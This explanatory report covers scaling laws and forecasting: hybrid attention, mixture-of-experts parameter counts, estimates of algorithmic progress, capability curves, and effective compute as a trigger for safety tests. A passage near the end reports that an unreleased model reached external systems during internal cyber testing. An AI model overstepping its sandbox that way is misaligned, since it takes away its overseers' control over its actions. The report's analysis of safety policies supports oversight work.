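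The institute then trained the hybrid at 7 billion parameters, where it already had a Transformer to compare it with. Both forecasts were within 0.3 percent of the final loss, or about 0.006 nats. The hybrid's final loss was about 0.03 nats lower than the Transformer's, a gap several times larger than the forecasting errors. Researchers rarely train both designs at the larger size, as the institute did here. The hybrid also reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens.

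The forecasts beyond 7 billion parameters are less certain. The institute projects that the hybrid will need 1.7 times fewer tokens than the Transformer at 7 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. But its 32-billion-parameter Transformer reached a loss of 2.02, beating its forecast of 2.05 by as much as the hybrid's lead at 7 billion, and there is no hybrid of that size to show whether that design would also beat its forecast. At 10²² FLOP, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two designs runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the Transformer's.

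Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 also mix Gated DeltaNet with attention. In the ArchSpace runs, the closest thing to a public scaling ladder for that design, Qwen3.5's measured lead over OLMo3 shrank slowly as compute grew. Olmo Hybrid's version of the layer differs in that it can flip the sign of stored entries as well as fade them. This made a large difference on small artificial tasks, such as tracking a variable's value through a long program.

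### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax used a hybrid of Lightning Attention and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01, then went back to full attention in every layer for M2. The company's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, explained in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025) that the hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including in small models. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team designed a proxy test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but Sun did not know whether the test would still track real performance at the next scale up.

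MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results at M2's full size. The first five rows of the table come from pretrained models and the last two from models fine-tuned on example answers.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
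| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a language learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A developer who saw only the first three rows would have chosen the hybrid, which needs less compute. The fine-tuned results are more mixed than the long-context ones, and the hybrid did best on some of the agent tasks.

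However, MiniMax made these hybrids by continuing to train models that had started with full attention. According to Sun, they failed because the patterns a model uses to retrieve distant text form early, and later training can hardly change them. If so, the experiment is better evidence about converting a model than about training a hybrid from the start. Kimi Linear started as a hybrid and did well on long texts.

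Sun's other complaints concern things that a scaling curve leaves out. In theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs are limited by memory access, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax discovered a serious precision problem in an earlier model only during reinforcement learning. Comparisons can also go out of date, because a new mix of training text may reverse them.

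MiniMax has since changed its attention design again. Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens with their sparse attention, and found that it matched full attention on benchmarks. The next model, M3, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. This design reuses most of the software written for full attention, which addresses part of Sun's objection.

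### Mixture of experts: active and total parameters

A mixture of experts leaves attention unchanged and saves compute by sending each token through only a few of its experts, so it has far fewer active parameters than total parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of scaling laws for these models, counts training compute from active parameters when comparing them with dense models. Matching the models by total parameters instead can change which one performs better. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, by the count of SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would use about 27 times as much compute per token as K3 and probably reach a lower loss on the same text. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would use about the same compute as K3 and probably reach a higher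 loss.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion | 3 billion | 6.3% | Three linear layers to one full |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% | Full |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 69 linear layers, 24 full |

The same ambiguity affects tokens per parameter. MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens, which is about 3,000 per active parameter but only 127 per total parameter. A rule such as 20 tokens per parameter is of little use for these models unless it specifies which parameters to count.

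Scaling laws for mixtures of experts therefore need more inputs than N and D. An early one, in *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (2024), was fitted to models with 4 to 32 experts, built on dense networks of 100 to 730 million parameters. K3 has 896 experts, so applying that law to K3 would mean extrapolating in expert count as well as compute. A team at Tencent ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and fitted a law with five inputs: training data, total size, active size, the number of active experts and the share of experts that every token uses. Under this law, the best active share shrinks as total size grows, so a ladder that keeps the share fixed would understate what a large mixture of experts can do.

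Models with the same total and active parameter counts can still differ in quality. MiniMax compared two models, each with 17.8 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, one with 32 large experts and the other with 128 smaller ones. The model with smaller experts scored 24.1 on MATH and the other scored 19.6, but their MMLU scores were within half a point. The results of Microsoft's tests of expert layouts also depended on details that neither parameter count captures.

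It is less clear whether the gain over dense models grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses cases in which extra experts mainly change the constants of the scaling law, not its exponents, which would make the compute multiplier the same at every size. Very small models don't follow that pattern. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures of experts with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models when both trained on 200 million tokens, the usual 20 per active parameter, but better when both trained on 4 billion. With 20 million active parameters, they did worse at 400 million tokens and better at 2 billion. A team that ran only the short tests would have rejected mixtures of experts, which most of the largest open models now use.

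## Forecasting future models from compute and algorithmic progress

A developer can forecast its next model from its own scaling ladder, but investors, governments and independent researchers don't have one, and many companies publish neither the size of their models nor the compute they used. Outsiders therefore usually forecast from effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a new recipe has a compute multiplier of 3 over an old one, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new recipe counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old recipe.

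### From spending to a benchmark score

The forecaster estimates physical compute by multiplying developers' projected spending on their largest training runs by the FLOP a dollar buys, which rises as chips improve. Multiplying physical compute by the expected gain from algorithms and data gives effective compute. A curve fitted to earlier models then converts effective compute into a predicted capability, such as a benchmark score.

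Suppose spending grows 2.5-fold a year and each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. Physical compute then grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 12-fold over two years. Suppose also that today's best model scores 20 percent on a benchmark and that scores follow the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues with an exponent of 0.3. The table shows the two-year forecast for four rates of algorithmic progress.

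| Gain from algorithms and data, per year | Effective compute after two years | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 28 times today's | 55% |
| 3 times | 110 times | 68% |
| 10 times | 1,200 times | 83% |
| 64 times | 50,000 times | 94% |

Physical compute is the same in every row, so the whole spread comes from the middle step. The rates of 1.5 and 64 are the ends of the current interval around one widely used estimate of the gain, about threefold a year.

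### How fast do algorithms improve?

That estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with their sizes, training tokens and losses on standard test texts. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with two replacements:

N_eff = N·e^(a·(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D·e^(b·(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. In the formula, a newer model has more effective parameters and data than its actual amounts, and a and b are the growth rates that best fit the losses. Because compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

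The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The original 95 percent interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to gains of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. Anson Ho reports in an Epoch AI newsletter post that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year but left the central estimate unchanged.

Compounding this rate of algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also note that better algorithms and bigger budgets came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. When they kept only designs older than the Transformer, the central estimate of the doubling time changed little, to 8.8 months, but the interval around it became too wide to distinguish progress from decline.

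Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Algorithms vary between laboratories, which choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' improvements to data and underestimates progress. If better algorithms let a laboratory compete with less data, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation where algorithms improved by 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and unobserved algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent.

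Whitfill also offers a rough argument that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments give a data exponent, β, of around 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The exponential rate of progress has β in the denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would overstate that rate ninefold. Correcting it would reduce a threefold gain per year to a gain of about 13 percent per year.

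Whitfill calls this a first pass, and there is good reason to discount it. The experiments measured how fast the reducible loss falls, whereas Ho and colleagues left out the floor and fitted the total loss, which falls more slowly. If a third of the loss were reducible, an exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.12. Leaving out the floor could therefore explain much of the gap. It would not distort the rate of progress, because it shrinks the numerator by the same proportion as the exponent. The selection problem remains, and the direction of its bias is unknown.

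Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much to settle the rate. Those in Epoch AI's list have central figures between 3 and 20 times a year for pretraining, or mostly pretraining. Some track the least compute needed to reach a given capability level, which is very noisy when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that comparison would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

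Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Some of the measured gain may also be of little use for forecasting the best models. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability. But the larger model must already exist, so distillation doesn't show that the same compute could reach a new capability.

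### Better data or better models?

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training the old and new recipes themselves. In September 2026, a small experiment of this kind separated the effects of data and model design. The experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 choices were GPT-2's recipe and web pages linked from Reddit, and the 2025 choices were OLMo-2's recipe and a heavily filtered web scrape. They trained combinations of these at budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

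At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7. The gain from the oldest pairing of recipe and data to the newest was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the period, which is less than the 44-fold product of the two multipliers. The separate figures therefore can't simply be multiplied, although the benchmark scores were close to a sum of a data effect and a model effect.

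A gain of 1.57 times a year is much slower than threefold, but the experimenters give several reasons why the two aren't equivalent. Many changes to model design help only at large scale or with long texts, and they may matter mainly because they let a huge run finish without breaking down. Small models may also benefit more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste, whereas a large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to train repeatedly on what remains. Both effects would make data look more important at 10¹⁹ FLOP than it is for a frontier model. The experimenters also left out synthetic data and text written by experts, and they tuned mainly the learning rate. Choosing a different recipe or dataset for each year would have changed the numbers.

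Scale-dependent gains are a problem for the three-step forecast, which multiplies compute growth by algorithmic progress as if they were independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gain at 2023 compute, in logarithmic terms, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the gain from that switch grows with the size of the run. If spending slows, measured algorithmic progress should therefore slow too.

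### Capability curves across many developers' models

The last step of the forecast needs a curve relating compute to capability for models from different companies. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) was an early test of this, using 11 designs at 36 sizes that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. Because models divide their compute differently between parameters and tokens, the researchers first estimated each model's loss from those two quantities. They then converted the loss into scaled compute, the amount an ideally balanced run would need to reach the same loss. An S-shaped curve related scaled compute to the average score on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

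To test the curves, they held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the held-out scores. The average error was 6 points for forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with larger increases. Individual tasks were harder to predict, as they are for developers forecasting from their own scaling ladders. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but a few had much larger ones. The test also required some models to score well above chance.

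An outsider also has to know the training compute of the models in the fit, and the gain in ability from added compute varies widely between model families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto measured this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's models in several sizes. They condensed scores on eight common benchmarks into three numbers, which kept about 97 percent of the variation. The first number reflects general ability and accounts for nearly 80 percent. Within a family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in Meta's older OPT family.

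For each new task, they therefore fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts performance from the three numbers instead of from compute. For the main test, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the performance of the 30 stronger models. The table covers four tasks from the literature on emergent abilities. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted only models trained with at most a quarter of that compute, because too many of the others were already close to perfect. The errors are root-mean-square values in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors.

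| Task | Error when predicting from training compute | Error when predicting from the three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The same approach used weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on a test of AI agents, with an error of about 1.5 points, though two models are a small sample.

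The method predicts a model's agent score from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the model must already exist or the forecaster must predict those scores first. It can help estimate how a model will do on an expensive or dangerous test from its results on simple ones, but it doesn't show how capable the next model will be. Its predictions could also be inaccurate if benchmark questions leak into training text.

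*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* returns to compute but forecasts the best score attainable with a given amount instead of the average score. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve through the 98th percentile of scores, so only about 2 percent of models at a given compute should score above it. Many different groups had post-trained these models before they were scored. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the estimated attainable scores are 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on the hardest school competition mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

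To see whether a curve lasts, they split the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 percent, which means that up to 4 percent could be above it, twice the intended share. By this measure, a baseline that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the curve, so compute helped less than the smooth plots might suggest. The test also compared periods only within the range of compute that both covered, so it shows that the curves held up over a few months but doesn't show that they extend to models trained with more compute.

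Mathematics was the main exception, because its curve kept moving up. The researchers estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hardest mathematics problems rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Because a single rate of algorithmic progress can't describe both benchmarks, the threefold figure is a poor guide to any particular ability, especially one developers train for directly.

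### A model seven months ahead of trend

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this claim against the trend in an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. The trend is a straight line fitted to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

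The choice of benchmarks could have hidden the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests, and the gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Some early comparisons also used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability.

The evidence is less clear for finding new weaknesses than for exploiting known ones. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but these organizations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software.

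The line is a trend over time, so the result doesn't show that a forecast from compute would have failed. If Mythos Preview used far more compute than its predecessors, it could be seven months ahead of that trend and still match a compute forecast. Without the compute figure, outsiders can't tell whether the lead came from a larger run, better algorithms or training aimed at security tasks.

The trend line itself is unstable. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, that is the difference between a 2.8-fold and a 5.9-fold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

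### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Laboratories could use effective compute to decide when to test for dangerous abilities, for example by requiring new tests whenever it has grown fourfold since the last ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy similarly included a scaling buffer, meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would stay below the danger level even after sixfold scaling. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It had used observation and rough predictions instead.

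Such a buffer is hard to set because the exponent is uncertain when success rates are low, which also makes dangerous abilities hard to forecast. If the danger level is a 10 percent success rate, the direct law predicts that a model with a sixth of the compute needed to reach it will have a success rate of 3.7 percent if the exponent is 0.2, and 0.9 percent if it is 0.4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, schedules risk reports and separate model analyses by time and judgment rather than by multiples of compute. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also analyzes a model separately when it releases one significantly more capable than those already assessed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

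The policy still uses effective compute as an illustration. One threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and the policy's example of a normal year has three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, or 9-fold growth in effective compute. Twice that pace would be 81-fold growth in a year. But if algorithms normally improve 10-fold a year, normal growth is 30-fold, and an 81-fold year is only 1.3 times the usual pace. If they improve 1.5-fold, it is 2.9 times the usual pace. The baseline is uncertain enough that 81-fold growth could fall on either side of the threshold.

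Other companies also organize their policies around capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, uses compute thresholds set in law, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. These legal thresholds are fixed amounts of training compute, which are easier to check than multiples of effective compute but don't account for better algorithms. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that 9 specify how often to evaluate.

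A fourfold trigger would also be hard to apply consistently. The table shows how often new tests would be due if physical compute tripled every year, using Ho's central estimate of algorithmic progress, the two ends of his interval, and the older threefold estimate.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time for effective compute to grow fourfold |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.3 months |
| 3 times | 7.6 months |
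| 10 times | 4.9 months |
| 50 times | 3.3 months |

A laboratory can measure its own gains more precisely than an outsider, by training models with its old and new recipes side by side. But the multiplier it measures on general text may be far lower than the one for the dangerous task. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, seven months of progress is about a 3.6-fold increase. A jump like that of Mythos Preview would then use up nearly all of the interval between tests, even if effective compute measured on general text had hardly changed.

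Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can improve a model while adding little or nothing to its pretraining compute. Danger can arise after pretraining, as OpenAI found in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

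A compute trigger can still serve as a backstop, because a laboratory knows its physical compute before a run and can schedule tests in advance. The trigger should also count reward-training compute and assume algorithmic progress at the fast end of the range, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed one could. Laboratories would still need to test directly for the dangerous ability during training.
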